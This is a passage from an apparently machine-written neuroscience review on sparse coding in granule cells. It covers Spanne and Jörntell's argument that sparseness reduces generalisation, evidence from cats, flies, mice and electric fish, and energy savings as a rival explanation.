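None of these studies ran a direct test, which would be to block APL, train flies on one smell, and then make them choose between a similar smell and a very different one. If generalisation depends on overlap, blocking APL should increase generalisation, because the codes for similar smells become more alike. If having few active cells makes the learned rule simpler and more general, blocking APL should reduce generalisation.

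### The case against sparse coding as a goal

Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, disputed a near-consensus that sparse coding has only benefits. They argued that its advantages come with several trade-offs, the most serious being a lower capacity for generalisation. They also questioned the usefulness of sparseness as a measure and the quality of the experimental evidence for sparse coding. Their university, Lund, quoted Jörntell as calling their conclusions controversial.

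Spanne and Jörntell proposed that brains can get the same learning speed and memory capacity without very low activity. One mechanism is silent synapses, which connect two neurons but have no detectable effect. These are in effect zero weights, so this mechanism relies on weight sparsity. Another is inhibitory interneurons, which can cancel out activity that different patterns have in common. Spanne and Jörntell argue that combining these mechanisms with less extreme sparseness would improve generalisation and make it easier to learn models of a complex world.

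Their doubts about the evidence came partly from Jörntell's own recordings. *Spatiotemporal network coding of physiological mossy fiber inputs* (2017) describes his group's work on cats without a functioning cerebrum. Granule cells in these cats were active even at rest and fired bursts of impulses when something touched the animal. Each cell also received similar kinds of input, whereas classic theory assumes that it combines different kinds. The paper notes that other groups did find such combinations in mice.

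Later results support parts of both positions. Granule cells are densely active during movement, which counts against very sparse coding as a general rule for brains, but Fleming and colleagues found that these cells can respond very sparsely to single stimuli. Xie and colleagues predict such differences, with denser codes in regions that control smooth movements and sparser ones in regions that sort stimuli into categories. On generalisation, the models of neural populations largely support Spanne and Jörntell's position, at least for random connections. The experiments on flies and mice don't settle the matter, because blocking inhibition changed the activity level, the overlap between codes and the strength of responses at the same time.

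### Saving energy

The main rival explanation for sparse activity is that it saves energy. Bricken and colleagues cite estimates that impulses account for about 20% of the brain's energy use. If so, halving the number of impulses would directly save about 10% of the total.

But saving energy doesn't fully explain this pattern of activity very well, because sending signals to cells that stay silent also uses energy. In the electric fish, more than 90% of granule cells receive a signal when the fish produces a pulse, but only about 20% fire. Fleming and colleagues likewise found that many silent granule cells were receiving input, since they began to respond once inhibition was removed.

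Granule cells can also respond to combinations of stimuli. When the researchers presented a tone and an air puff together, 488 of the 1,162 granule cells they classified responded to the combination but to neither stimulus alone. With inhibition blocked, these cells began to respond to the separate stimuli as well. Neurons that receive input from granule cells could use such combination responses to learn something about the combination that doesn't apply to its parts.

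Lin and colleagues' results are also hard to explain by energy use alone. If extra activity had harmed their flies by using too much energy, it would probably have impaired learning about dissimilar smells too, but it did not. Lower energy use and better discrimination could both have favoured sparse activity during evolution, even if sparse codes do not generalise better.
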